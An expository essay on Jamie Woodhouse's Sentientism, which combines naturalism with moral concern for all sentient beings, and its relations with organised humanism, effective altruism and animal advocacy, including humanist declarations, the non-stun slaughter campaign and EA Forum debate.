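# Sentientism and its relations with humanism, effective altruism and animal advocacy

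## What Sentientism asks people to believe and whom it asks them to care about

Sentientism is a worldview committed to forming beliefs from evidence and reasoning and to giving moral consideration to every being that can have experiences. Its main promoter, Jamie Woodhouse, sums it up as "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings". Both the ideas and the word are much older than his project, but writers on animal ethics have mostly used the word for the moral commitment alone. Since the late 2010s Woodhouse has promoted the two commitments together through a website, a podcast and various online groups. He has looked for support among humanists, animal advocates and effective altruists (people who use evidence to work out how to do the most good with limited resources).

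Woodhouse, born in 1971, studied business at Aston University in Birmingham and spent most of his corporate career as a consultant. According to Emma Park, who interviewed him in 2023 for the *Freethinker*, he grew up in a broadly Anglican tradition, became an atheist in his teens and turned to humanism because its positive moral values attracted him. He became a vegetarian at about 25. Many years later he concluded that the same reasoning should have made him a vegan, and he became one around 2017 or 2018. This led him to reconsider his humanism. He decided that he cared about other people because they could suffer and flourish and wanted to live, not because they were human, so he could find no reason to care only about people.

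### Two tests

In the FAQ on the Sentientism website, Woodhouse defines sentience as the capacity to have experiences, both bad (suffering) and good (flourishing). He prefers the word to "consciousness" because some writers include planning, creativity or intelligence in consciousness, and he does not want a being's moral standing to depend on these abilities. He leaves it to science to determine which beings are sentient, and expects the answers to be provisional and probabilistic. On his reading of the evidence, humans and nearly all other animals are sentient, while plants, rocks and a few very simple animals such as sea sponges almost certainly are not. An alien or an artificial intelligence would count morally if it turned out to be sentient.

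Naturalism, the commitment about belief, is a rule for deciding what is real. Evidence is always incomplete, so a naturalist holds beliefs with more or less confidence and revises them when better evidence arrives. Woodhouse contrasts this with faith, dogma and revelation, which he thinks lead to harmful decisions. He also thinks they are arbitrary, because a practically endless number of claims lack good evidence and a believer has no good reason to pick one over the rest.

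The other commitment is to include every sentient being in one's moral scope, the set of beings whose interests one counts for their own sake.

Someone can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. An atheist who believes in ghosts fails on naturalism, even if she is a vegan who would not hurt a wasp, because good evidence does not support her belief. Atheism concerns only gods, while Woodhouse wants people to use evidence to settle every question. A secular humanist who has no supernatural beliefs but thinks that only human beings matter morally passes on naturalism and fails on scope.

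The Sentientism site has a page of near misses, people whom visitors nominated as sentientists but who, in Woodhouse's judgement, fall short. One is Jimmy Videle, a vegan farmer and writer whose worldview has some supernatural elements. Another is the psychologist Paul Bloom, an atheist. Woodhouse calls his moral scope unclear and says he does not seem to have given up animal products. The page also lists a director at the animal rights organisation PETA who is vegan and, by Woodhouse's account, weighs evidence in a broadly naturalistic way, but is a Christian Scientist. Her case suggests that weighing evidence this way is not enough if a person still holds supernatural beliefs. A religious identity does not by itself exclude someone, since Sentientism's *We are Sentientists* page lists the law professor Maneesha Deckha as a Hindu, an atheist and a naturalist.

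The test of scope also covers what people do. Woodhouse counts the novelist Adrian Tchaikovsky as a near miss because Tchaikovsky accepts the wider moral scope "conceptually (not yet in practice)". Woodhouse judges humanists by the same standard in Sentientism's *Is Humanism good enough?*, as part of his case for extending humanism. He says most humanists buy products that require killing animals, and he takes this as evidence that they give animals no meaningful consideration, whatever they profess.

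Biology may not be able to supply the boundary that the moral test needs. Woodhouse told Park that moral consideration is "a clean dividing line", because anyone may do anything to a being that lacks it. In *Where Does Sentience Begin?*, Veit (2026) argues that it is a mistake to look for a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals. He and Bryce Huebner first made this case in 2020, about research on animal consciousness in general. They started from a 1646 letter in which Descartes considered three possibilities: that no other animals are sentient, that some are, or that all are, to a degree that varies with their biological complexity. Descartes rejected the last because it would mean that oysters and sponges are minimally sentient.

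Woodhouse's appeal to probability works well enough when we don't know whether an oyster feels anything, but it helps less if oysters are in fact slightly sentient. He does say that even minimally sentient beings warrant a meaningful level of consideration. If sentience diminishes gradually, that rule could also cover sponges, which he now excludes.

### The word before Woodhouse

In the older sense of the word, the vegan who believes in ghosts would count as a sentientist, because that sense doesn't depend on her views about the dead. The earliest formal use Woodhouse has found is in Joseph L. Lewis's 1975 paper against the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling, "Homo Sapienism: Critique of Roe v. Wade and Abortion". Lewis argued that a being's membership of the human species should count whether or not it is sentient. He used "intelligent sentientism" for the possibility of extending the same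 standing to other intelligent life, such as genetically engineered humans or aliens. According to Woodhouse, the paper ignores sentient animals altogether.

Two years later John Rodman used the word as a criticism. His paper "The Liberation of Nature?" attacked writers who had argued against speciesism (giving a being less consideration merely because of its species), among them Brigid Brophy, Richard Ryder and Peter Singer. In Singer's ethics, a being deserves moral concern if it has interests, which requires the capacity to suffer or enjoy. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it will suffer, while nothing that happens to a stone can matter to it. Rodman thought that Singer had widened the boundary of moral concern to include most animals but had left the rest of nature "in a state of thinghood", of value only as a resource for "an elite of sentient beings".

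Woodhouse accepts the description, writing in the FAQ that Sentientism does discriminate against things that are not sentient, "but for good reason". He told Park that all value comes back to experience. He cares deeply about plants, rivers and trees, but only because of what they do for sentient beings. He also thinks species have no value beyond that of their individual members, and he is comfortable with farmed species dwindling towards zero once people stop breeding them.

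This is a fair answer to a charge of indifference to nature, since rivers and forests matter a great deal to the animals that live in them. But it does not answer Rodman's objection to treating the river as a resource in the first place. On Rodman's view, but not on Woodhouse's, it could be a loss if, for example, a rare moss disappeared from an island that no sentient being will ever visit or depend on. Woodhouse argues that good and bad outcomes make sense only from the perspective of some being they affect, which is more or less the claim Rodman disputed.

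People can be sentientists without settling this, however. Woodhouse's profiles describe several people as having "at least" a sentiocentric moral scope, meaning that they give moral consideration to all sentient beings and perhaps to other things. One of them, the researcher Maja Cullen, describes her perspective as "radical, ecocentrist". Moral consideration for all sentient beings is the minimum that sentientism requires, and Woodhouse's belief that experience is the root of all value is a personal addition.

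Woodhouse broadened the meaning of the word. He argues that Brophy, Singer and Ryder had worked within a naturalistic outlook from the start, and that many people in animal ethics assumed one without saying so, at least when deciding which beings matter. They could therefore use "sentientism" and "sentiocentrism" interchangeably. Woodhouse proposes keeping "sentiocentrism" for the ethical view alone, which a religious believer can hold, and using "Sentientism" for a worldview that has the same moral scope and applies evidence and reason in every domain. Many writers still treat the two words as synonyms. A philosopher who defends "sentientism" in print is probably defending the ethical claim and may never have heard of Woodhouse.

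### What it leaves open, and the minimum

Woodhouse also wanted a position more neutral than Singer's utilitarianism or Ryder's later theory, painism, and he calls the result a "platform". Utilitarians, who judge actions by the suffering and flourishing they bring about, can accept it. So can people who believe that sentient beings have rights, or who think of ethics as the practice of virtues such as kindness, or as a duty of care. These people would disagree about a painful experiment on mice that promised to cure a disease. The utilitarian might weigh the mice's suffering against the patients', while the believer in rights might reject that comparison. Woodhouse asks only that they give the mice moral consideration. He is also neutral on whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, and on the ultimate nature of consciousness.

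Park asked Woodhouse how a single worldview could be consistent with so many ethical systems. He replied that it excludes any system that disregards some group of sentient beings, as well as the theory that right and wrong are whatever God commands, the kind of relativism that accepts whatever a group agrees on, and moral nihilism. The FAQ also rules out retribution, the wish to harm wrongdoers simply because they deserve it, on the grounds that universal compassion undermines it. Many people who believe in rights also believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment, so the platform is a little narrower than its description suggests.

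Sentientists need not agree that all sentient beings count equally. Those who favour equality argue that a simple creature's pain may be just as visceral and important to that creature, and that humans can ease their own suffering in ways other animals cannot, such as by understanding its cause or taking medicine. Others give more consideration to beings they estimate to be more sentient, or vary it according to interests and capabilities. In the FAQ, Woodhouse raises the old question of whether to save a chicken or a human from a burning building, but does not answer it. When Park pressed him on whether killing a cow is as bad as killing a baby, he said that he would not say so, but that both were bad and needless.

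At minimum, sentientism holds that nobody should needlessly harm or kill a sentient being. Some of Woodhouse's statements, including the short one on Sentientism's Eventbrite page, add "exploit", which is stricter because people can exploit an animal without hurting it. Woodhouse told Park that harming an animal, like harming a person, requires a strong justification. He thinks survival can justify it, as can medical research in very rare cases, but not the pleasure of eating meat. He would put a neighbour in a chokehold if that were the only way to stop the man torturing his dog. People who accept the minimum can interpret "needlessly" differently. Woodhouse thinks the minimum commits sentientists to veganism, but some who call themselves sentientists disagree.

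### The movement in 2026

In 2023 Woodhouse told Park that the movement had "no governance, no money, no membership", which is still roughly right. Sentientism's *Groups* page, as of spring 2026, describes a worldview with nothing to join except online forums, which are open to anyone interested, sentientist or not. People from around 100 countries have taken part, most of them without any professional connection to the subject. According to the same page, there are millions of sentientists, most of whom have never heard the word. That figure counts everyone whose views fit the definition, so it doesn't measure the movement's following.

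The podcast *Sentientism* is the most substantial thing Woodhouse has built. He published episode 247 on 7 June 2026. It has had somewhat fewer guests than episodes, because a few people have appeared twice and some recent episodes, including that one, are recordings of Woodhouse's appearances on other people's shows. He also speaks in schools and to teachers of religious education.

Sentientism's in-person meetings began in July 2025 with a picnic in Regent's Park, London, which its website advertised as the first. They have been small. The event page for the *Sentientist Afternoon* of 7 December 2025 lists 13 people attending. An afternoon on economics in March 2026 drew 15, and another afternoon in May drew 8. The *Sentientist online meet-up* on education drew 26.

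Sentientism may become more formally organised. In a post about the October meetup (Sentientism, 2025), Woodhouse wrote that he was considering setting up a UK charity, to bring more governance and perhaps some funding and staff, and that he had drafted a constitution. Sentientism's *Lunch (or just a drink) in London on 15th March?*, an update from early 2026, reports that the application has been submitted and that the regulator has sent its first questions. The update also thanks five supporters by name for helping to cover costs, so Sentientism now has some money, though very little.

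### Guests, suspects and sentientists

Well-known people are connected with the project in very different ways. The loosest connection is an appearance on the podcast, where Woodhouse asks each guest "what's real?", "who matters?" and how to make a better world. Guests have included the philosopher A.C. Grayling and PETA's president, Ingrid Newkirk. Agreeing to appear doesn't mean that a guest accepts Sentientism. Several guests fall just short of its definition, and in February 2026 the writer Mari Andrew came on to discuss spirituality.

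Woodhouse also keeps a list of "suspected sentientists". On the messaging service Telegram, Sentientism's channel describes them as people "we think" meet the definition but who have not said so themselves. Anyone can nominate a candidate through a web form, which is how the physicist Max Tegmark was added. Sentientism's *Testimonial Category* page for suspects includes the singer Billie Eilish, the journalist Ezra Klein, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and the late Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights. Greta Thunberg is also listed, with a caveat about her views on the supernatural. Inclusion reflects Woodhouse's opinion, and the people listed may not know about it. Despite the channel's description, a few of them do call themselves sentientists.

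Only such a declaration amounts to endorsement. The website has a "wall" where people can make one by adding a tile with their name and reasons. Woodhouse's tile begins "I'm a sentientist because" and gives his reasons. Many of the other tiles, though, are third-person biographies of podcast guests that read as though Woodhouse wrote them. They end with much the same statement, that the guest is vegan and has a naturalistic worldview and a sentiocentric moral scope. These tiles are weaker evidence of endorsement than a statement in the person's own words.

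## Sentientism and organised humanism

Woodhouse came to Sentientism from humanism, and humanists were the obvious first audience for it. Organised humanism consists mainly of membership bodies for non-religious people, such as Humanists UK and the American Humanist Association. Many belong to Humanists International, a federation called the International Humanist and Ethical Union (IHEU) until 2019. Humanists already reject the supernatural, so nearly all their disagreement with Woodhouse is about which beings matter and what people owe them.

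### The argument from consistency

Woodhouse's case appears most compactly in *A New Dimension for Humanism?*, written with Amy Halpern-Laff, who promotes plant-based food in humanist communities. The article was published in *The Humanist*, the American Humanist Association's magazine. It argues that humanists care about other people because people can suffer and flourish. Since other animals can too, humanists should, to be consistent, give them moral consideration.

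Humanist organisations accept that animals are sentient, so the argument depends on its claim about why humanists care about people. The article supports that claim partly with an evolutionary account, in which humans evolved to cooperate and feel compassion, at first for family and friends, and then reasoned their way to including everyone. That may explain how the concern arose, but it doesn't show what justifies it. The article also states the claim conditionally, and some humanists could reject it.

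One of the reference works that Humanists UK quotes on its page defining humanism describes a commitment to the "centrality of human persons" and grounds ethics in autonomy and moral equality. On this view, a doctor should not deceive a patient, even painlessly, because the patient is entitled to run her own life. This reason does not extend to sheep, which have no plans for their lives to respect. Others appeal to reciprocity. According to The Humanist's *When the Human in Humanism Isn't Enough*, the philosopher Roger Scruton argued that rights and responsibilities are distinctive to the human condition and make no sense beyond it.

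The same article quotes Tom Regan's reply that some humans also lack whatever ability we choose as the basis for moral concern. A newborn baby can't run her own life or keep a bargain, and no humanist concludes that she doesn't count. The argument works well against anyone who grounds moral concern only in agency or reciprocity. It works less well against a humanist who thinks that suffering gives a being one sort of claim and agency a further, stronger one, though that humanist already agrees that animals have a claim.

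In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defends the preference for humans without appealing to any special human ability. He argues that "it's a human being" is a reason in itself. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. Racists, when they had to justify themselves, relied on false claims about the intellect or morals of the people they oppressed. The preference for humans doesn't depend on such claims, and it requires believing only that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more to the universe. Williams admits that this difference from racism doesn't prove the preference isn't a prejudice. He was not defending organised humanism, which he teases in his opening paragraphs and then sets aside.

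Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu have criticised Williams, and Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends him against them. One objection to Williams, from Ned Hettinger's notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, is that humans who side with animals also judge from a human point of view, so they don't need a cosmic one either.

Woodhouse disagrees with Williams, saying in Park's *Sentientism interview with Jamie Woodhouse* (2023) that belonging to a species, even the human one, has no moral significance in itself. But he may not need to refute Williams, because the reason Williams gives humanists for putting humans first is compatible with the sentientist minimum of not harming animals needlessly. A firefighter, for example, can rescue the people before the dog and still think it wrong to torture the dog.

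Michael Nugent, an Irish atheist campaigner, reaches Woodhouse's conclusion by appealing to fairness. He starts from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which rational people choose the principles of a society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or sick. Nugent adds that they should not know their species either. Someone who might turn out to be a battery hen would presumably forbid battery cages. But a humanist who thinks fairness holds only between beings who can keep agreements would reject this addition because it already assumes that people owe the hen justice.

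Woodhouse told Park that universal compassion "can just be a choice". He has also said that he finds his position almost tautological, because morality means caring about others and every sentient being is an other. Someone who thinks of morality as the terms on which people live together would reject that definition without being inconsistent.

### What humanists have declared

Humanists International's *Amsterdam Declaration 2002* (2002) does not mention animals. It extends a duty of care to "all of humanity including future generations", and its closest reference to other species is a line about responsibility for the natural world. Its replacement, the organisation's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), keeps the duty to humanity and adds "and beyond this to all sentient beings". It also grounds morality in "the ability of living things to suffer and flourish", whereas the 2002 text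 referred to human nature and a concern for others.

Woodhouse's argument starts from a claim close to this one. A humanist who would rather ground ethics in agency or reciprocity now disagrees with both Woodhouse and her movement's main statement of belief. The statement's wording is loose, however. "Living things" includes oak trees, which flourish in the ordinary sense without feeling anything, and leaves out a sentient machine, which the duty to "all sentient beings" would cover.

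The 2022 text mentions rights only for humans. It affirms the dignity of "the individual", but the same sentence refers to the right of "every human" to freedom and development, and the only legal rights it mentions are human rights. It also does not specify what a duty of care to a pig involves. Humanists International's *Animal Welfare*, an undated draft policy from the IHEU years, offers one interpretation, though the federation lists its ratification as unknown. It holds that humans must not inflict avoidable pain, and that the rules for slaughtering animals for meat should be based on this principle. A farmer could comply by killing the pig painlessly, but Woodhouse considers killing it for food a needless harm even then.

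Humanists UK goes about as far, defining a humanist as someone who makes ethical decisions based on reason, empathy and "a concern for human beings and other ...". Yet the same page describes humanists as having put human welfare and happiness at the centre of their ethics. The list in Humanists UK's *The Humanist Approach* refers more vaguely to caring for "the world, the people, and other animals around them".

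Newer declarations on particular subjects still focus on people. Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) reproduces ten principles that the federation adopted in Luxembourg. Only the ninth mentions animals, extending responsibilities to future generations, the ecosystem and "the wider animal kingdom". The principles call for aligning AI with human goals, desires and needs, and do not mention the possibility that an AI could be sentient. Woodhouse thinks it unwise to offer a powerful AI our current values, given how humans treat weaker beings.

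### From human rights to sentient rights

Humanists stop short of extending rights to other sentient beings, and Woodhouse would like to remove that limit. In *From Human rights to sentient rights*, published by OpenGlobalRights, he argues that if the purpose of rights is to reduce suffering and help beings flourish, every being that can suffer should have them. Nothing else needs them, so rivers and corporations would not qualify. He credits the term "sentient rights" to the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane.

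Woodhouse has also adapted the United Nations' 1948 declaration of human rights into Sentientism's *Universal Declaration of Sentient Rights*, a thought experiment. Some articles transfer easily to other animals. A cow, for example, can benefit from a right not to be tortured without knowing that she has it. It is harder to transfer the right to marry with "free and full consent", or to apply to a fox the duties to the community that the draft gives every sentient being. He lists many such problems himself, including whether animals need rights they can't use.

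More seriously, Woodhouse's draft makes beings equal in dignity and rights only if they have "an equivalent level of sentience", and allows rights to vary with sentience and capabilities. A woman with severe brain damage might therefore have fewer rights than other people, whereas the 2022 humanist declaration gives her the same rights because she is human. Woodhouse surely doesn't intend this, and he asks whether rights should vary by degree at all, but until he has an answer, humanists have good reason to prefer the existing rule.

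Parents would also lose some freedom. The 1948 declaration lets them choose their children's education, but Woodhouse's version limits that choice to education committed to evidence, reason and moral consideration for all sentient beings. That could exclude many religious schools, even though the draft keeps freedom of religion.

### Campaigns, food and the name

Woodhouse's main complaint is that humanists don't act on what they have declared. In *Is Humanism good enough?*, on the Sentientism website, he writes that he could find only one humanist campaign focused on animals, which opposed slaughter without stunning. It seemed to him to be motivated as much by opposition to religious privilege as by concern for the animals.

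That campaign is still running. British law requires slaughterers to stun animals so that they feel no pain when they are cut, but exempts halal and kosher meat. Humanists UK's *Animal welfare laws*, last reviewed in April 2026, reports that about 88% of animals in halal slaughter are stunned anyway, while none are in kosher slaughter. It cites RSPCA figures showing that 26.7 million chickens, 3.1 million sheep and 35,000 cattle were killed without stunning in 2024. Humanists UK wants Parliament to end the exemption or, failing that, to make producers label the meat.

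Humanists UK's motive for opposing non-stun slaughter is hard to judge from outside. LSE's *The ethical quandary of non stun animal slaughter* describes a fear among people in animal welfare policy that some supporters of a ban are motivated by religious animus, though it doesn't single out humanists. The RSPCA and the British Veterinary Association also favour stunning, so Humanists UK has a respectable welfare case whatever its members feel about religion.

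Woodhouse's criticism that the work is narrow is better supported. Humanists UK endorses the Five Freedoms, a standard list that includes freedom from hunger, pain and distress, and says it doesn't want to duplicate the work of specialist animal charities. An older version of its policy page claimed support for "every major effort to improve animal welfare" before Parliament in recent decades, but all the past work listed on the current page concerns unstunned slaughter. When the government consulted on a national food strategy for England, Humanists UK (2019) again asked it to end the exemptions. In its petition *End non-stun slaughter*, the charity describes itself as standing up for "human and animal rights", which is bolder language than the 2022 declaration's, although the animals would still be killed under the change it requests.

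The usual evidence on humanists' diets is a show of hands in 2019. The Humanist article reports that about 40% of an audience of around a thousand British humanists said they were vegan or vegetarian. This is weak evidence despite the audience's size, because these people were keen enough to attend a humanist event, they answered in front of each other, and someone estimated the result by eye. Nearly 5 million people in Britain call themselves humanists, according to Humanists UK, and most of them probably never go to such events. The figure also combines vegans with vegetarians, who may still buy milk and eggs. A useful survey would sample self-described humanists at random and count the two groups separately. Even if 40% were right, most humanists would still eat animals, as Woodhouse claims.

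The article calls for humanist groups to serve only plant-based food. Before the pandemic, Halpern-Laff had started a scheme for this called Green Sunday, which uses the day many communities meet as an occasion to include all sentient beings in their "circle of moral obligation". Several humanist communities had begun to adopt it.

Woodhouse objects mainly to the word "humanism", though, because he thinks it encourages people to focus on one species and gives them an excuse for not changing. He once tried to add a paragraph about this to Wikipedia's article on humanism, but it disappeared almost immediately. Humanists had raised the problem long before him. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, New Humanist's *Thoughts on animals* suggested reconsidering "the centrality of humans to humanism". Singer declined to sign a humanist manifesto and explained why in a 2004 article, "Taking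 Humanism Beyond Speciesism", which Premier Christianity's *Peter Singer's deadly logic takes humans to the cliff's edge* mentions.

### How humanists reply

Many humanists tell Woodhouse that their movement already covers animals, so it doesn't need replacing. They can point to the 2022 declaration and the Humanists UK definition. He welcomes both, but responds by citing the movement's record on campaigns and food. They also say that "sentientism" is a clumsy word that could confuse people and divide a useful movement. He has some sympathy with this, and says it made him hesitate before working on the project. Even Nugent, who supports the philosophy, thinks the label might need changing. Division seems unlikely while Sentientism's own meetings are so small. Woodhouse says he wants at least to keep up "a constructive pressure" on humanism.

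Humanists UK's official explanation of the name is that humanists make ethical decisions with their human capacity to reason instead of looking to an external authority. The name contrasts humanism with theism, not with some kind of "animalism". This is a good defence of the word, but it gives no reason to count animals for less. The *New Humanist* article made much the same distinction, noting that a bonobo couldn't sign up to humanism, and concluded that a movement made up of humans need not serve only humans.

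Several of these replies came up in 2023, when the Central London Humanists' podcast interviewed Woodhouse and then discussed his views in his absence. In the Humanism Now episode *Jamie Woodhouse on Sentientism plus Humanist Approaches to Asylum Policy*, the co-host Alavari "AJ" Jeevathol called himself both a humanist and a sentientist, and said he had been moving towards veganism for a couple of years. But he defended humanism's name, arguing that humanists value the human perspective because it is the one they have, not because humans are the high point of creation.

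The host, James Hodgson, thought the best argument against Woodhouse was that people should sort out human problems first, since everyone has limited time and energy. The panel had just discussed one such problem, the treatment of asylum seekers. Hodgson reported Woodhouse's view that people can work on all these issues in parallel. AJ agreed in the end, because he thought that overcoming hostility to foreigners and indifference to chickens draws on the same psychological resources. Limited time is a fair reason for a humanist charity to campaign mostly for people, but not for it to serve chicken at its annual dinner, since a bean stew takes no longer to cook.

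AJ also rejected the idea that humanists must be vegan. He said humanism has no doctrine to enforce, though he thought veganism could be a very good idea. The 2002 declaration described humanism as "imposing no creed upon its adherents". But humanists do take moral positions without a creed. The 2022 text, for example, rejects all forms of racism and prejudice. A humanist body could oppose animal farming in the same way without expelling members who eat animal products.

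The third panellist, Audrey Simmons of the Association of Black Humanists, was sympathetic but doubtful about the scale of the task. She observed that people love their dogs but stamp on spiders, and that whole economies depend on using animals. She expected change to take generations.

### Speakers and supporters

Humanist groups have shown interest in Woodhouse's ideas by inviting him to speak, though the invitations don't commit them to anything. He gave Dorset Humanists a talk called "Taking Humanism to the Next Level", and in April 2023 he spoke to Central London Humanists on whether Sentientism is the future of humanism. According to Sentientism's *Can Humanists and Atheists Break Free From Human Supremacism?*, Halpern-Laff arranged a headline Saturday night slot for the two of them at the American Humanist Association's annual conference.

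The human rights campaigner Peter Tatchell has gone further on this question than any other well-known humanist. Woodhouse titled their podcast episode "Humanism will Evolve into Sentientism". Tatchell's prediction, as quoted in Sentientism's *Peter Tatchell*, is more cautious and begins with "maybe", but he adds that he would like to see this happen and to help bring it about. In the episode notes on the Sentientism site, he compares extending rights to all sentient beings with the struggle to have human rights cover gay people.

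The philosopher A. C. Grayling is a vice-president of Humanists UK. His October 2022 episode is titled "I agree wholeheartedly with Sentientism". He has been a vegetarian since about 1980. In an interview quoted in Sentientism's *A. C. Grayling*, he concedes that his position is illogical and that he should really be a vegan, but says that veganism takes up time and thought and "there are other things to do with one's life". This is an example of the gap between belief and practice that Woodhouse complains of.

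It is less clear whether Andrew Copson, the chief executive of Humanists UK, supports Sentientism. Woodhouse describes one of his videos as "a compelling case for Sentientism", because Copson discusses the suffering that humans cause through food, animal testing and labour. But Woodhouse also notes that Copson introduces humanism in terms of human welfare and fulfilment, and never says that these practices should end.

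Woodhouse complained on Telegram that, of 18 episodes of the Humanists UK podcast *What I Believe*, he thought only two had mentioned animals. In 2026 the charity devoted an entire episode of another series, *Unholy Histories*, to animals. Humanists UK begins the story with a 1789 footnote in which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. A century later Henry Salt, a socialist and former Eton master, helped found the Humanitarian League, which campaigned against vivisection, blood sports and corporal punishment from 1891 to 1919. In his 1892 book on animals' rights, Salt argued that if humans have rights, animals have them too, because they share the capacities on which human rights depend.

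The episode traces Salt's argument through Brigid Brophy, whom Humanists UK calls a humanist, to Ryder and Singer. Woodhouse counts these three among the founders of his tradition. Their place in humanist history supports the reply that humanism has long included concern for animals and needs no new name. It also makes Humanists International's present position harder to defend, because Salt wanted rights for animals and the organisation still affirms rights only for humans.

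## Sentientism and effective altruism

Many effective altruists already gave animals the moral consideration that Woodhouse wanted from humanists. The distinctive task of effective altruism (EA) is ranking ways of doing good, such as working out which charity would achieve the most with a £10,000 donation. Members disagree about the rankings, and the movement surveys their views. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises about 1,850 people's replies to the 2024 survey.

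Sentientism shares effective altruism's (EA's) commitment to evidence and reason, and EA's concern often extends beyond humans. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Future-proof ethics* mentions animals, potentially even insects, and above all future generations as some of the movement's more unusual priorities. Sentientism differs from EA mainly in specifying which beings matter morally rather than how to decide what to do first.

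### A donor with £10,000

Suppose a donor with £10,000 is choosing between mosquito nets that protect children from malaria, a campaign to get hens out of cages, and research on preventing an AI catastrophe. The figures here are invented. The nets would save two children, who would each live another 60 years, for a total of 120 years of human life. The campaign would keep 20,000 hens out of cages for a year. The research would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one in a billion, which on average would save eight people. If each of them had 40 years left, that would be 320 years of human life.

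A sentientist donor would count the children, the hens and everyone the catastrophe would kill, while a donor who cared only about people would ignore the hens. But the sentientist can't rank the hen campaign without an exchange rate between hens' welfare and human life. If sparing a hen a year in a cage is worth a fiftieth of a year of human life, the campaign scores 400 and comes first. At a thousandth, it scores 20 and comes last. Either rate is compatible with sentientism. In Clearer Thinking's *Evidence, reason, and compassion for all sentient beings* (2022), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Woodhouse thought it reasonable to put a human's suffering ahead of a dog's, a dog's ahead of a chicken's and a chicken's ahead of a spider's, but he gave no ratios.

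The donor must also decide how far to trust a figure like one in a billion. If the real reduction in risk is a tenth of that, the research scores 32 and falls below the nets. She also has to decide whether extinction would be worse because it would prevent future generations from existing, which would make the research far more valuable. One of Woodhouse's views counts against this. In *Animal Liberation Now!*, a 2023 Sentientism podcast episode, Peter Singer observed that without farming there would be no more chickens, and Woodhouse replied that a chicken that doesn't exist can't be harmed. By the same reasoning, extinction would not harm people who were never born. Other sentientists can disagree with him about this.

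### Woodhouse's proposal to effective altruists

Woodhouse argued for Sentientism on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In his post, he first asked whether EA needed an underlying philosophy and whether Sentientism could be that philosophy. He later retitled the post "Sentientism: Improving the human epistemology and ethics baseline". It probably dates from around 2019, since it comes just before a comment of his that links to an article from April of that year. He must have revised the text later, because it mentions people from more than 90 countries, while he counted 43 and then 56 in comments written after the post.

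Woodhouse argued that the values of Sentientism and effective altruism (EA) match, since both movements rely on evidence and reason and have a broad moral scope. He also suggested that promoting Sentientism might be a useful EA initiative. In the comments, he explained that billions of people believe and act without evidence, reason or broad compassion, and that this worsens many of the problems EA tackles.

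Some readers downvoted the post without giving reasons. One commenter regretted this because a negative judgement could teach the author something. Another replied that votes exist mainly to help other readers, and that people would vote less if they had to explain their votes. Woodhouse asked the downvoters for their thoughts. A third commenter wrote that both questions in the original title showed "a lack of basic understanding of effective altruism".

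The fullest reply came from a commenter called Aidan, who agreed with basically all of Sentientism's claims but didn't want people to associate EA strongly with it. Aidan argued that "effective altruism is a question, not an ideology", so nobody should have to accept a particular ethics to care about it. Aidan also objected that Sentientism leaves most of the important disputes in ethics unresolved, including whether only consequences matter, how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and whether benefits in the distant future count for less. The donor would need a view on that last question before she could compare AI research with nets.

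Woodhouse agreed that Sentientism is not a comprehensive moral system. He wanted a simple baseline, and wondered whether bringing large numbers of people up to it might be worth more than the intricacies of traditional philosophy. He expected many effective altruists to find Sentientism "unremarkable or even obvious". This reasonably answers the complaint about gaps, but it undermines the proposal in the original title. If effective altruists already find the baseline obvious, they gain little by adopting it, and the case for promoting it depends on its effect on everyone else.

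### Would spreading the worldview do good?

In other comments on the forum, where he writes as JamieWoodhouse, he asks whether promoting a worldview could count as "meta-EA", work that helps other people do good instead of helping anyone directly. He also suggests that arguably every problem humans cause comes from a failure of compassion, an unfounded belief or both. That is too broad, because two kind and well-informed towns can drain a shared reservoir if neither trusts the other to save water.

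Woodhouse told Greenberg that the world's suffering comes from false beliefs, not really from a lack of compassion. He gave the example of people who place a god, a leader or a party above ordinary sentient beings. Greenberg thought that much of the damage came from extreme overconfidence. He distinguished believing in the Bible from believing that everyone must strictly obey every sentence of it. If he is right, teaching people to be less certain of their beliefs might prevent much of the harm without asking anyone to give up a religion.

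Even if Woodhouse's diagnosis is correct, an effective altruist would want to know how much good promoting Sentientism does per pound spent. A useful trial would introduce a random half of its participants to Sentientism and check a year later whether they ate, gave or voted differently from the other half. Researchers could compare the cost of any change with the cost of, say, the hen campaign. Woodhouse has offered only anecdotes. He says that for some people in his online community the word named a view they already held, while for others it led to different personal and institutional decisions.

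Singer told Woodhouse about a study he had carried out with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which exposure to animal ethics affected what students chose to eat. The study is some evidence that teaching animal ethics can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that promoting a whole worldview works, or that sentientism's naturalism contributes anything.

Findings from the Sentience Institute are less encouraging. Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis founded this American think tank in 2017, on EA principles, to study how people come to extend moral concern to more beings. It is separate from Woodhouse's similarly named project. In one of its polls, 47% of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, and agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University later got the same result. Woodhouse told Greenberg about the institute's finding that many meat-eaters want to ban factory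 farming, though nearly everybody still buys from factory farms. If so many people already profess compassion for animals without acting on it, persuading more people to profess it may change little.

Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, discussed a possible alternative with Woodhouse. According to the notes to Sentientism's *How can we do the most good for non-human animals?*, social movements have historically succeeded more by changing institutions than by changing individuals, as in the British and American anti-slavery campaigns. This favours campaigning for a ban on cages over asking people one at a time to adopt a worldview. Individuals can also drive institutional change, according to the notes, so converts might still be useful if they went on to campaign.

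### Religious and meat-eating effective altruists

Sentientism's naturalism would exclude some people already in EA. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports that 79.8% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. The survey had 3,567 respondents, so several hundred were probably religious. The 2024 survey did not ask about religion, because its organisers rotate questions on religion, politics and diet to save space.

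Some religious members have their own groups. Bauman's *EA for Christians Annual Survey results* describes a spring 2022 survey of 78 people in one of them. Nearly all knew about EA before joining the group, and about half of the 50 who completed the full survey said their involvement in EA had since increased significantly.

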